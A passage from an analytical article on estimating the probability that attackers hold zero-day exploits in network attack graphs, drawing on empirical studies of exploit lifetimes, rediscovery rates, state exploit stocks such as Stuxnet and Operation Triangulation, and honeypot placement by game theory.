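|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 72.5 hours | – |
| Public web server | 45.8% | 15.2 hours | 0.12 |
| Central file server | 62.3% | 8.9 hours | 0.08 |
| One office workstation | 38.5% | 25.4 hours | 0.14 |

An unknown flaw is most dangerous in the file server because that server links the office machines to those that manage the plant, even though it is inside the network and controls no equipment. The risk passes 10% if the chance that an attacker has an exploit for the file server is above about 0.08. Weakening the firewall rules cut the mean time by a further 40% in the file-server case but hardly changed it in the web-server case.

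Baiardi and Sammartino's experiment can't support their conclusion that a flaw's location predicts the damage better than its severity does, because every injected flaw had the maximum severity. It shows only that location matters a great deal when severity is fixed. The file-server figure also depends on how the attacker reaches the server. Their method requires the attacker to reach a machine before using the zero-day, but they describe this case as a supply-chain attack or a stolen insider credential that gives immediate control. Immediate control would make the zero-day a parentless placeholder, which ignores the defences in front of the server.

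They tested three of the 54 machines and none of the 1,431 pairs. They also attached each zero-day to a machine rather than to a product. The plant has 20 office workstations, and if they run the same software, an exploit for one would work on all of them. In that case the 38.5% is probably too low, because the attacker could choose a workstation whose user has access to the plant.

### Exploits missing from the graph

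Every calculation here needs a graph that already contains the right placeholders. *Towards Security Metrics* explicitly assumes that the analyst knows which zero-day exploits are feasible and which paths they belong to, and that only their likelihoods are uncertain. If the analyst of the toy network forgot that the firewall runs its own software, the calculated chance of reaching host 2 with an ssh exploit would fall from 0.221 to 0.154, and one of the three dangerous pairs would disappear.

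Larger omissions can hide the easiest attack. In the rsh network, testing every set of up to three placeholders would not reveal the route through an infected USB drive.

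## What do records of real zero-days say about the probabilities?

An analyst can estimate a possession probability from two quantities that researchers have tried to measure. One is r, the average number of exploits for a product that the attacker gains each year. The other is L, the average number of years an exploit works before someone publishes or fixes the flaw.

### From a rate and a lifetime to a probability

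A shop that receives ten customers an hour, each staying half an hour, has five people in it on average. By the same arithmetic, an attacker holds rL exploits for the product on average. If the exploits arrive independently and at random, the number held follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of holding none is exp(−rL). Therefore

possession probability = 1 − exp(−rL)

This probability depends on the average lifetime of an exploit, not on how lifetimes vary around it. An attacker who gains 0.2 exploits a year, lasting five years on average, has at least one at any given time with probability 1 − exp(−1), or 63%.

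The value of 0.08 from the diversity papers fits many combinations of r and L. They describe very different attackers.

| Average life of an exploit | Rate that gives 0.08 | Chance of holding one at some point in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | one a year | 0.66 |
| 1 year | one every 12 years | 0.15 |
| 6.9 years | one every 83 years | 0.09 |

The last column is 1 − exp(−r(L + 1)), because an exploit that arrives during the year also counts. For an attacker who can wait a year, the chance of having a working exploit may therefore be eight times the figure of 0.08 or hardly above it, depending on how quickly exploits appear and stop working.

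The formula is less reliable if exploits arrive in batches, for example when a researcher learns to recognise a new kind of mistake. If the 0.2 exploits a year came in batches of four that all stopped working at the same time, the probability would fall from 63% to 22%. The formula also describes an attacker who has been collecting exploits for a long time, whereas one who started last year has had less time to build up a stock.

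### How many flaws somebody already knows about

*Empirical Estimates and Observations of 0Day Vulnerabilities* (McQueen et al., 2009) multiplies rate by lifetime to estimate how many flaws, across all software, someone has discovered but nobody has announced or patched on a given day. The estimate measures discovery, one of the four events in the first section, and includes discovery by anyone, not just attackers.

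They started with 491 flaws that researchers had sold to two companies, which then reported them to the software makers. The time from that report to the public announcement averaged 132 days. They assumed that every flaw in the US national vulnerability database had been secret for a similar length of time before its announcement, then counted how many were secret on each day. The count was about 2,500 for 2006, the worst year. Multiplying the average number of announcements per day by the average time kept secret gave much the same result.

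The 132 days exclude the time between discovery and report. An unnamed research group supplied discovery dates for another 15 flaws, which had stayed secret for 256 days on average. Using these lifetimes raised the estimate to about 4,500, though 15 flaws from one group are weak evidence for a claim about all software.

These totals cannot serve directly as a prior for one attacker. Suppose researchers publish ten flaws a year in a program, and each was secret for 132 days. On an average day, 3.6 unpublished flaws are known to somebody, and the chance that somebody knows of at least one is 97%. But most of the people in this sample were in the process of getting the flaw fixed. If a particular attacker finds one in fifty of the flaws and keeps each for the same time, the chance that it has at least one on an average day is only 7%.

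### How long an exploit lasts

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, measured the use of zero-days instead of their discovery. They searched records of program files downloaded by 11 million computers running Symantec's security software, looking for malicious files that had appeared before anyone disclosed the flaw they exploited. They found 18 zero-days disclosed between 2008 and 2011, including 11 that nobody had previously identified as zero-days. The attacks had run for 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. Aitel (2012), in *Pickles and 0day*, recalled a similar 2007 figure of 348 days.

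*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the US research organisation RAND, reports a much longer life. It uses data on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, obtained from a private group that finds flaws and writes exploits for them. In a talk on the study with the same title, Ablon treats the group as a stand-in for a nation-state. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years after the group discovered the flaw. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years and another quarter more than 9.5 years.

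Much of the gap between 312 days and 6.9 years comes from how the studies treat flaws that are still secret. Bilge and Dumitras could see only flaws that someone eventually disclosed, within a window of about four years. The study by McQueen and colleagues also left out flaws that stayed secret, because a second group had found and published all 15 flaws in it. More than half of the flaws in the RAND data were still secret when the study ended. Ablon and Bogart included them by using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate life expectancy while some patients are still alive.

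Leaving out survivors makes the average lifetime look much shorter. Suppose exploits die at a constant rate and last 6.9 years on average, but a researcher sees only those that die within four years. The average lifetime in that sample would be about 1.8 years.

The RAND average has its own weakness. So many flaws were still alive that it depends on extending a curve beyond most of the data, and Ablon and Bogart could use only 127 of the 207 exploits to calculate it. Their range of 5.39 to 8.84 years can only be the uncertainty in the average, although they describe it as the likely lifespan of any given exploit. Half of all exploits fall outside the much wider range of 1.5 to 9.5 years.

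Brown, an exploit seller at the firm Exodus, disputed the result in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, putting the average closer to one year and the maximum at three. The RAND data give this lower estimate some support, since exploits that the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. But bought exploits made up only 4% of the data, or about eight cases.

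The figures may also describe exploits with different histories. Each use of an exploit gives defenders a chance to notice it, so an exploit sold to many customers should have a shorter life than one held in reserve. If an attacker gains 0.1 exploits a year, the probability of having at least one working exploit is 10% when exploits last one year and 50% when they last 6.9 years. The dispute over lifetimes therefore matters as much as most of the modelling choices in the earlier sections.

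### How often two people find the same flaw

An attacker can lose an exploit when someone else finds the flaw and reports it. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, measured how often flaws are rediscovered. They collected 2,679 records of flaws, nearly all rated high or critical, and counted those that two parties had reported independently.

The last column of the table is a separate calculation. It shows how long an exploit would last on average if each rate were the constant yearly chance of rediscovery and nothing else could end it.

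| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rate | Implied average life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% | 8.7 years |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% | 4.0 years |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% | 6.6 years |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% | 28 years |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% | 7.4 years |

The OpenSSL figure is the least reliable. Two groups found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other, but the project's records credit only one.

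Ablon and Bogart found lower rates than Herr and colleagues did. Others had discovered and disclosed 0.87% of the private group's stock of zero-days after 90 days, and 5.76% after a year. Herr and colleagues found rates of 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android after three months.

The two studies compare different groups of people. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that any two parties both reported to the maker. Many of these people search the same popular products with similar automated tools, often for a reward. Ablon and Bogart compared a private stock of zero-days with public knowledge. The stock's owners may look for different flaws and use different methods, so Ablon and Bogart's lower rate is probably the better guide to a skilled attacker's exploits.

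Both rates also depend on the time allowed for a second discovery. Herr and colleagues could observe a second report only until the maker released a patch, since few people report a flaw that is already public. Others would have longer to find a flaw that stayed unpatched for a full year. Ablon and Bogart's rate rises to 40% when they treat all 14 years as a single period.

Their yearly rediscovery rate of 5.76% does not fit their lifetime estimate well. If exploits last 6.9 years on average and die at a constant rate, 13.5% should die each year, more than twice as many. Ablon's talk helps explain the difference. The 5.76% is the median over separate years, which varied a great deal. A flaw the group found in December also counts towards that year's stock, although others had only a few weeks to find it. An analyst who needs L should therefore take it from the lifetimes rather than work backwards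 from the rediscovery rate.

Herr and colleagues corrected their own figures. The first version of their study relied on labels in Chrome's bug tracker that marked reports as duplicates, but many of those reports came from Google's automatic testing system finding the same bug again, or from one person reporting it twice. Checking the records by hand lowered the rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each. According to their summary, the first version had also suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected each year. They removed this estimate because there is no public evidence on how government-held flaws differ from others.

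A low rediscovery rate has two possible explanations, which lead to different priors. The software may contain so many flaws that two searchers seldom find the same one, or its flaws may be very hard to find. In the first case, patching one flaw does little to stop an attacker from finding another, so r stays high. In the second, each patch removes a flaw that the attacker would struggle to replace. Ablon and Bogart's data could not distinguish between the two explanations.

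### How often one group gains an exploit

Evidence on r is much scarcer than evidence on L, because estimating r requires knowing what one attacker found over many years. The RAND data are a rough substitute. Ablon's talk lists the 207 exploits by vendor, and dividing each vendor's count by 14 years gives the rate at which the group gained exploits for that vendor's products.

| Vendor | Exploits in 14 years | Rate per year | Possession if L is 1 year | Possession if L is 6.9 years |
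|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 55 | 3.9 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Linux | 39 | 2.8 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Apple | 14 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Average of the 60 smallest vendors outside Sun/Oracle | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

A prior of 0.08 looks far too low for the most common operating systems when the attacker is like this group, but it is reasonable for a minor vendor's software if exploits last about a year.

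These probabilities are too high for most nodes in an attack graph. A vendor sells many products, and the attacker needs an exploit for the one on the network. Only 71 of the 207 exploits worked remotely, and many of the others required an account on the machine. If the same share applies to the smaller vendors, the probabilities in the last row fall to 0.04 and 0.22. That row also leaves out vendors if the group found nothing in their products. However, the group chose which products to search, and an attacker with a particular target could concentrate on the products its target uses.

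A group with these skills usually turns a newly found flaw into a working exploit quickly. Half of the exploits took 22 days or less to develop, and only 10% took more than 90 days.

Attackers can sometimes buy a flaw instead of searching for one. In 2012, Bilge and Dumitras put the market value of a new flaw at between $5,000 and $250,000. By 2017, according to Herr and colleagues, the broker Zerodium was advertising rewards of several million dollars for flaws in software such as Apple's iOS. These figures are estimates and offers rather than recorded sales, and they better reflect prices for flaws in the most desirable phones and browsers than in an ordinary server program.

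The cost of maintaining a supply of exploits is more relevant than the price of one exploit to whether an attacker has a zero-day. RAND estimated that a programme to maintain at least five working cyber weapons would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years. That is $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year, though a cyber weapon includes more than the exploit used to gain access.

Ablon and Bogart conclude that "any serious attacker can always get an affordable zero-day for almost any target". If they are right, the possession probability for such an attacker is close to 1. The formula understates it because it treats exploits as arriving at random, whereas a buyer can order one for a particular target when they need it.

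### Zero-days that defenders caught in use

Google's threat intelligence group publishes a yearly count of zero-days that attackers have used. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 for 2025. It defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was public.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zero-days | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| In operating systems | 33 | 31 | 39 |
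| In mobile devices | 17 | 9 | 15 |
| Used by groups linked to China | 12 | 5 | at least 10 |
| Used by financially motivated groups | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Of the 90 zero-days, 43 were in products for businesses, the highest number and share so far. About half of those 43 were in security and networking products, such as the firewalls that act as barriers in the earlier attack graphs. Browsers made up less than 10% of the total. Microsoft had 25, Google 11 and Apple 8, according to SecurityWeek's *Google: Half of 2025's 90 Exploited Zero-Days Aimed at Enterprises*. Another 20 vendors had one each.

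*Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (The Record, 2026) reports that Google could link only 42 of the 90 to a type of attacker. Commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware and the exploits it needs, definitely or probably accounted for 18 of the 42. For the first time, that was more than Google attributed to traditional state espionage groups. This suggests that possessing a zero-day no longer depends only on an attacker's own skill, since a customer can pay to use one that someone else found.

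All of these numbers count only the zero-days that somebody detected and disclosed. For a zero-day to be counted, an attacker has to use it, a defender has to notice, and an analyst has to trace the intrusion to an unknown flaw. All 90 flaws now have patches, so the count excludes exploits that still work as zero-days. Because the count depends on detection as well as use, it gives a lower limit on use.

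Detection can also come late. By the spring of 2025, Google had counted 75 zero-days exploited in 2024 and 98 in 2023, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025). Those counts have since risen to 78 and 100.

A change in the count may reflect a change in detection rather than in attacks. Charrier and colleagues think browser zero-days fell partly because browsers are better protected, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding. They counted 14 zero-days in network edge devices, such as routers, and think this is an undercount because most of these devices cannot run software that detects intrusions. Priors proportional to the counts would give too little weight to the products that defenders watch least.

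Bilge and Dumitras's study can be used to estimate roughly how many zero-days go undetected. Symantec's analysts listed 31 zero-days for the same four years, and the study's automated search found only 7 of them. If the search found the same fraction of all zero-days in use, its 18 finds imply a total of about 80. The two lists together contain 42, so about half were missed by both. The paper's yearly figures for the analysts' list add up to 43, not 31, which would raise the total to about 110 but leave the missing share at about half. The true share is probably larger, because attacks that are hard to detect are likely to be missed by both methods.

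The number of computers a zero-day reaches is also a poor guide to the risk for a particular network. Of the 18 zero-days, 15 reached no more than 102 of the 11 million computers. The average computer had almost no chance of encountering one of these, but the attackers did not choose their targets at random. For a defender with something worth stealing, the chance that an interested attacker has an exploit is a better starting point than the average computer's chance of being attacked.

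### When AI finds flaws in bulk

Most of these records predate AI systems that can search code for flaws on a large scale. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that, in the period to 2027, AI would affect cyber attacks most significantly by helping to find flaws and develop exploits. By May 2026, it was warning of a "patch wave", a surge of security fixes as AI uncovers many hidden flaws in a short time, according to ThaiCERT's *National Cyber Security Centre warns that AI is accelerating vulnerability discovery* (2026).

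Faster discovery raises r, because attackers gain exploits more often, and lowers L, because defenders find and fix the same flaws sooner. If r rose tenfold and L fell to a tenth of its value, the probability of possession would not change.

In practice, L cannot fall that far, because it includes both the time until a defender finds the flaw and the time to deliver a patch. RAND found that minor software updates arrive every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. The table uses these intervals as the patching time. It assumes that an attacker initially gains 0.1 exploits per product per year and that defenders take five years to find a given flaw.

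| Speed of discovery | Possession, mobile phone | Possession, industrial control system |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Defenders 10 times faster | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Attackers 10 times faster | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Both 10 times faster | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Both 100 times faster | 0.65 | 1.00 |

When both sides speed up equally, possession rises, especially where patches are slow. The starting rates are invented, but this pattern does not depend on them. At a hundredfold speed-up, defenders find a flaw in 18 days, but the owner of an industrial system waits another 178 days for the fix. Software that nobody maintains never gets a fix, so faster discovery can only help the attacker.

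The last row is probably too pessimistic for products whose makers search thoroughly. A program contains a limited number of flaws, so r must eventually fall if defenders remove them faster than programmers add new ones. A maker that searches its code before release can also remove flaws that attackers would otherwise have years to find. A patch wave would shrink an attacker's existing stock too, by fixing some of the flaws in it.

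A patch wave also moves risk within an attack graph, from the zero-day placeholders to the known flaws. Once the maker publishes a patch, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but it remains open on every machine whose owner has not installed the fix. Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks on the zero-days they studied increased by a factor of 2 to 100,000 after disclosure. The NCSC forecast that AI would almost certainly improve attackers' ability to exploit known flaws. If an owner is slow to patch, the total risk could therefore rise even as the placeholder probabilities fall.

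## What happens to the estimate when the attacker is a state with a stock of exploits?

Records of real zero-days give, one product at a time, the probability that an attacker holds an exploit. k-zero-day safety assumes that attackers seldom hold several exploits at once. This assumption is weakest for a state that collects exploits, which is also the attacker that the owner of a very valuable asset has most reason to fear.

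### Operations that combined several zero-days

The Stuxnet worm was built to sabotage industrial equipment, probably in Iran. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (February 2011) counts four Windows flaws that had no patch when the worm used them. Two helped it spread, through removable drives and the print service, and two gave it fuller control of a machine it had already reached.

Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, called all four flaws previously unidentified. But according to Symantec's timeline, other malware was using the removable-drive flaw in November 2008, and a security magazine published details of the print flaw in April 2009, 17 months before Microsoft patched it. The attackers may therefore have discovered only some of the four themselves.

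The attack also does not show that the target had a k of 4, because Stuxnet did not need all four of its zero-day flaws. It could reach a new machine through either the print service or removable drives, and it could also use a known flaw that was two years old. The spare flaws still matter for the premise, which concerns how many flaws one attacker can hold at once.

Wang and colleagues use Stuxnet to argue that administrators should test critical networks against several zero-days at once. The conclusion is fair, but Stuxnet also counts against their premise, at least when the attacker is a state with a stock of exploits.

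In a later case, the attackers needed every flaw. Kaspersky's *Operation Triangulation* describes an attack on iPhones that began with an invisible message, required no action from the owner, and used four zero-days to take full control of the phone. Kaspersky's *Connecting the dots* counts five flaws in the chain, including the four zero-days. One of the zero-days used a hardware function that Apple had not documented, and Kaspersky could not explain how the attackers knew about it.

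Exploit chains that use three or more flaws are no longer exceptional on phones. Charrier and colleagues found several in 2025, which they attribute partly to better defences that force attackers to use more flaws to get the same access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes an iPhone chain with six flaws, several of which were zero-days when attackers used them.

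An attack graph can misrepresent these chains by treating their exploits as independent. If an analyst gave each of Triangulation's four zero-days its own placeholder with a probability of 0.08, the estimated chance that an attacker holds all four would be 0.00004, or about 1 in 24,000. But developers build such a chain to work as a unit, and a customer gets all of it or none, so one placeholder for the whole chain would be more realistic.

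### Exploits that travel together

The chance of holding several exploits depends on whether attackers who hold one tend to hold others. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) gives unusually direct evidence that they do. Coruna is a kit of 23 iPhone exploits, arranged in five complete chains that cover software versions released from 2019 to 2023. Google saw three different groups use it in 2025:

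- a customer of a surveillance company, in February;
- a suspected Russian espionage group, in the summer;
- a financially motivated group operating from China, by the end of the year.

Google does not know how the kit passed between them but suspects an active market in second-hand exploits.

According to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026), Apple had patched all the flaws in the Coruna kit by the time Google saw attackers use it, although earlier campaigns had used some of them as zero-days. Coruna is therefore not an example of one attacker holding 23 zero-days. It shows that exploits change hands in bundles, but it provides no estimate of how many unpatched flaws a typical state holds.

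DarkSword spread in a similar way while some of its flaws were still unpatched. From November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw surveillance vendors and suspected state groups use it against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. One group's version chose the wrong exploit for some phones, and Google suspects that part of it dates from months before the group acquired or used it. The suspected Russian group that had used Coruna later also used DarkSword. Multiplying separate probabilities is unsafe when an attacker who has one set of exploits also obtains another.

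States may share exploits internally too. Charrier and colleagues infer from the timing of attacks that espionage groups linked to China have become better at distributing exploits among themselves. A group that lacks an exploit may therefore be able to get it from another group linked to the same state.

### The same average from two populations

A simple example shows how much this can change an estimate. Suppose a tenth of attackers hold an exploit for any given product with probability 0.71, and the rest with probability 0.01. The average is

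0.1 × 0.71 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.08

which is the value that the diversity papers assume for every attacker. The figures 0.71 and 0.01 are invented. Within each group, assume that holding one exploit does not affect the chance of holding another.

| Exploits needed | Every attacker at 0.08 | Mixed population | Strong attackers only | Weak attackers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
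| 2 | 0.0064 | 0.050 | 0.50 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.036 | 0.36 | 0.000001 |
| 4 | 0.00004 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.00000001 |

For three exploits, the mixed figure is 0.1 × 0.71³ + 0.9 × 0.01³, or 0.036, and almost all of it comes from the strong attackers. This is about 70 times the 0.0005 that an analyst gets by cubing 0.08. The ratio is about 8 for two exploits and about 620 for four.

An analyst cannot detect the difference by studying one product, because both populations give 0.08. The chance of holding two exploits is the average of the squared probabilities, which equals the square of the average plus the variance between attackers:

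0.0064 + 0.0441 = 0.0505

Data on one product give the average chance that an attacker holds an exploit for it, but not how much that chance varies between attackers. If 8% of attackers held every exploit and the others held none, the average would still be 0.08, and the chance of holding three or even thirty exploits would also be 0.08. An average of 0.08 is therefore compatible with a chance of holding three exploits anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.08. To narrow this range, researchers would need to know how many exploits each attacker holds.

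Correlation also changes what a defender should infer from an intrusion. An attacker picked at random from the mixed population has a 0.08 chance of holding an exploit for a given product. If the defender learns that the attacker holds one for the first product, the chance that the attacker also holds one for a second rises to 0.0505 / 0.08, or 0.63. If the holdings were independent, it would stay at 0.08.

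Correlation raises the risk when an attacker needs all of several exploits and lowers it when any one will do. With three exploits, for example, the chance that an attacker holds at least one is 0.22 under independence but only 0.12 in the mixed population, because the exploits are concentrated among fewer attackers.

Both effects appear in the toy network, where the attacker needs only an ssh exploit under Policy 1 but also needs one of three other exploits under Policy 2. The table gives the probability that the attacker has the exploits each policy requires.

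| Attacker | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attacker at 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.018 | 78% |
| Mixed population | 0.08 | 0.070 | 13% |
| Weak | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 97% |
| Strong | 0.71 | 0.69 | 2% |

Policy 2 keeps out nearly all weak attackers but hardly affects strong ones, who almost always hold an exploit for at least one of the three alternatives. An administrator who relied on the 78% figure would greatly overestimate how well the change defends against a state.

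### An estimate for each attacker

In the example, the chance of holding all three exploits is 0.36 for a strong attacker and one in a million for a weak one, so 0.036 is not accurate for either. For a defender worried about a state, 0.36 is the relevant estimate.

The weight of one tenth for strong attackers should be adjusted to the target, because a network with valuable secrets attracts more capable attackers. If half of the likely attackers were strong, the average chance of holding one exploit would be 0.36 and the chance of holding three would be 0.18. An analyst who used the one-tenth weight from a general population would put the chance of holding three at 0.036.

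In a Bayesian attack graph, the analyst can add a node for the type of attacker and connect it to each product's placeholder for unknown vulnerabilities. Setting that node to "state" gives the estimate for a state attacker. Muñoz-González and colleagues objected to a node for whether anyone attacks at all, but this node represents who the attacker is, and the analyst can set its value before running the graph. RAND's five tiers of attacker could supply the types.

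Reporting the attacker types separately also shows how far extra flaws can help. If every attacker has a 0.08 chance of holding each exploit, a path must require two distinct flaws to bring the chance of an attacker holding every exploit needed below 1%. The path must require seven for the mixed population and 14 for the strong attackers alone. Few networks could put 14 well-isolated products in an attacker's way, so a defender facing a state also needs other defences.

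Even 0.36 could be too low, because the example treats exploits as independent within the strong group, although states differ from one another. If some states held nearly every exploit and others far fewer, with the same average of 0.71, the chance of holding all three would be higher than 0.71³ for the same reason as before.

### Getting what is missing

The estimate so far covers an attacker who can use only the exploits already in stock. A state with a particular target can study the network first and then buy or develop the exploits it lacks. The analyst then needs the probability that the state has an exploit by the time of the attack, rather than the probability that it has one at a random moment.

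Let p₀ be the chance that the attacker already holds the exploit, and a the average number of working exploits per year that a team would produce for that product if it worked on nothing else. If successes come at random, the chance of having at least one after T years is

1 − (1 − p₀) × exp(−aT)

The table uses this formula for an attacker who needs exploits for three different products. It assumes that each team produces one exploit a year on average and that no exploit expires in the meantime. A single team works on one missing exploit at a time, and three teams take one product each.

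| Preparation time | Stock at 0.71, one team | Stock at 0.71, three teams | No stock, one team | No stock, three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 months | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 1 year | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 2 years | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

A large budget matters most to the attacker who starts with no exploits. The attacker with a stock lacks only 0.87 of the three exploits on average, so extra teams would often have nothing to do, and the main constraint is time.

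The results depend heavily on the invented rate of one exploit a year. Wang and colleagues cite Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt's *Effort Estimates for Vulnerability Discovery Projects* (2012) as a source on how much effort new exploits take. An effort estimate converts easily into a rate. If a team has an even chance of producing an exploit within three months, the rate a is 2.8 exploits a year, and one team with no stock has a 0.52 chance of getting all three exploits within a year, compared with 0.08 at one exploit a year. A 2012 estimate would need updating before use, since software defences and the tools for finding flaws have changed.

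Symantec's account of Stuxnet gives a rough idea of what such preparation involves. The attackers would have needed the plant's design documents, which an insider or earlier malware may have stolen, and a copy of its control equipment to test their code. Symantec guesses that five to ten core developers, plus testers and managers, worked for about six months. That is 30 to 60 months of developer time, though much of it would have gone into the sabotage code. Symantec inferred all this from the worm's features and describes it as speculation.

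The attackers also improved their tools between attempts. They infected five organisations with a presence in Iran, some more than once, between June 2009 and May 2010. The earliest known version, from June 2009, did not use the removable-drive flaw, but the version from March 2010 did. The March version accounted for 69% of the infections Symantec could trace. Symantec warns that it recovered few samples of the early version, so this share may overstate the improvement. Still, a defender who measured the attackers' stock in June 2009 would have missed an exploit they used nine months later.

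Attackers can also steal information that helps them find new flaws. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 espionage campaign, linked to China, in which attackers stole intellectual property from technology companies, potentially including source code and development documents. The attackers could use it to look for flaws in products that the companies' customers run. The theft would raise *a* in the formula for those products, even if nobody had yet found a flaw in them.

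An attacker who can acquire missing exploits will choose the path that lacks the fewest, or the one that is cheapest to complete. On a path with k distinct flaws, the strong attacker in the example lacks 0.29k exploits on average, so raising k from 3 to 4 adds only 0.29 to the average number the attacker must acquire. A higher k mostly delays this attacker, which helps only if the defender uses the time, for example to replace software or detect the attacker's preparations.

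### Why a state may hold back

A state that has the exploits may still decide not to use them, because discovery can destroy their value. A security company reported Stuxnet on 17 June 2010, and by 14 September Microsoft had patched both flaws that helped it spread. Apple patched Triangulation's zero-days after Kaspersky reported them.

An attacker risks losing more when an attack uses more exploits. Suppose an operation has a 0.2 chance of being discovered, and the attacker loses every exploit used if it is. An attack with one exploit then loses 0.2 of an exploit on average, and an attack with three loses 0.6. A state might accept that loss for its most important target but not for an ordinary one. Raising k can therefore make a state less likely to use its exploits, even when it barely reduces the chance that the state has the ones it needs.

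An exploit can keep some of its value after it is discovered, however. Two exploits in the Coruna kit use flaws that Kaspersky exposed in its 2023 work on Triangulation, and attackers were still using the kit in 2025 against phones that owners had not updated. A customer who buys access from a surveillance vendor may also worry less about discovery than the vendor does, because the vendor has to replace the exploit.

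Another reason to keep exploits in reserve is that an intruder may get in without using one up, for example with a stolen password. Stuxnet's attackers, who had several zero-days, also used digital certificates stolen from two companies to make parts of the worm look like legitimate software.

Credential theft lowers the expected use of zero-days but not the total risk. Suppose every attacker has a 0.2 chance of stealing a login for host 1 in the toy network under Policy 2. An attacker with the login needs only an ssh exploit to reach host 2. The weak attacker's chance of success rises about 7.5-fold, from 0.0003 to 0.0022, while the strong attacker's stays close to 0.70. The strong attacker benefits mainly by exposing fewer exploits.

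Each extra step also gives the defender a chance to catch the attacker. If the strong attacker has an independent 0.2 chance of being caught at each step, three steps with three different exploits succeed with probability 0.36 × 0.8³, or 0.18. The number of distinct flaws needed to bring the chance of success below 1% falls from 14 to 9. A step can expose the attacker even if it reuses an exploit, so a longer path can lower the risk without raising k.

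Detection has to happen before the attacker reaches the asset. Kaspersky caught Triangulation by monitoring a corporate Wi-Fi network, although the malware could erase its traces from the phones. Stuxnet had existed for at least a year before anyone reported it, and Symantec thinks the attackers had probably completed their initial attack by then. In a calculation like this, 0.2 should be the chance of noticing a step in time to stop the next one.

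### Placing decoys against a hidden step

Game theory can model an attacker and a defender who respond to each other. In ordinary games, each side knows the other's options, but a defender doesn't know about an attacker's zero-day. *Cyber Deception against Zero-day Attacks* (Sayed, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) represents this difference by giving the attacker an attack graph with one more arrow than the defender's.

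The model is a zero-sum game between a defender and an attacker, played on a graph where each node is a machine and each arrow is an exploit that leads from one machine to another. The defender places a limited number of honeypots, which are decoys that look vulnerable, along the arrows. The attacker chooses a path from an entry machine to a target, gaining the value of each machine taken without meeting a honeypot and losing value for meeting one. Longer paths also carry a larger penalty, because more moves make an attack less stealthy.

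The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the best way for the defender to randomise the decoys on the graph that both sides know.
2. Add one hidden arrow, which only the attacker can use.
3. Calculate the attacker's reward while the defender keeps to the original plan, and repeat this for every plausible hidden arrow.

Sayed and colleagues tested this on a network of 20 machines and 22 known arrows, with three entry points and three targets. Without a zero-day, the attacker's expected reward was 153. The most damaging hidden arrow raised it to about 400, and even the tenth most damaging raised it to 307. Other arrows made no difference. The most damaging arrows opened several new paths, led to a machine close to a target, or both.

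The ten worst arrows all lead to three machines, numbered 7, 13 and 17. A defender could therefore watch those three closely without guessing which flaw an attacker might hold. This agrees with the result from the simulated industrial plant described earlier, where an unknown flaw did the most damage in a server that linked two parts of the network.

The figure of 400 may be too low for a well-informed attacker. Sayed and colleagues calculated one reward for an attacker who knows that the defender is unaware of the zero-day and another for an attacker who is unsure. Knowing more should never lower the reward, but for the worst arrow the attacker who knows gets 399 and the one who is unsure gets 401. This suggests that neither attacker is responding in the best possible way to the decoys actually in place.

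They then tried several ways of using the ranking to catch the attacker. Adding a decoy at random barely helped, but adding one where the analysis suggested caught the attacker more often. The defender could also do better without an extra decoy, by treating the machines near the most dangerous arrows as more valuable and recalculating the original plan. This helped less as the number of decoys grew, and made little difference beyond three.

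One of the methods weights each hidden arrow by the probability that it exists, so the defender must again choose a placeholder probability. When the defender doesn't know the probability, Sayed and colleagues plan for the worst hidden arrow instead. They also assume that a decoy on a hidden arrow can catch an attacker who uses that arrow, but an attacker with an exploit for the real machine may have no reason to touch the decoy.

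The larger limitation for a state attacker is that the method tests one hidden arrow at a time. Under Policy 2 in the toy network, no single zero-day gives access to host 2, so the test would find no dangerous flaw, even though an attacker with two exploits could reach that host. Sayed and colleagues leave sets of hidden arrows to later work. With 20 machines, there are up to 358 possible new arrows, and so up to 63,903 pairs, before the analyst removes the useless arrows.

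### A prior over how many exploits the attacker holds

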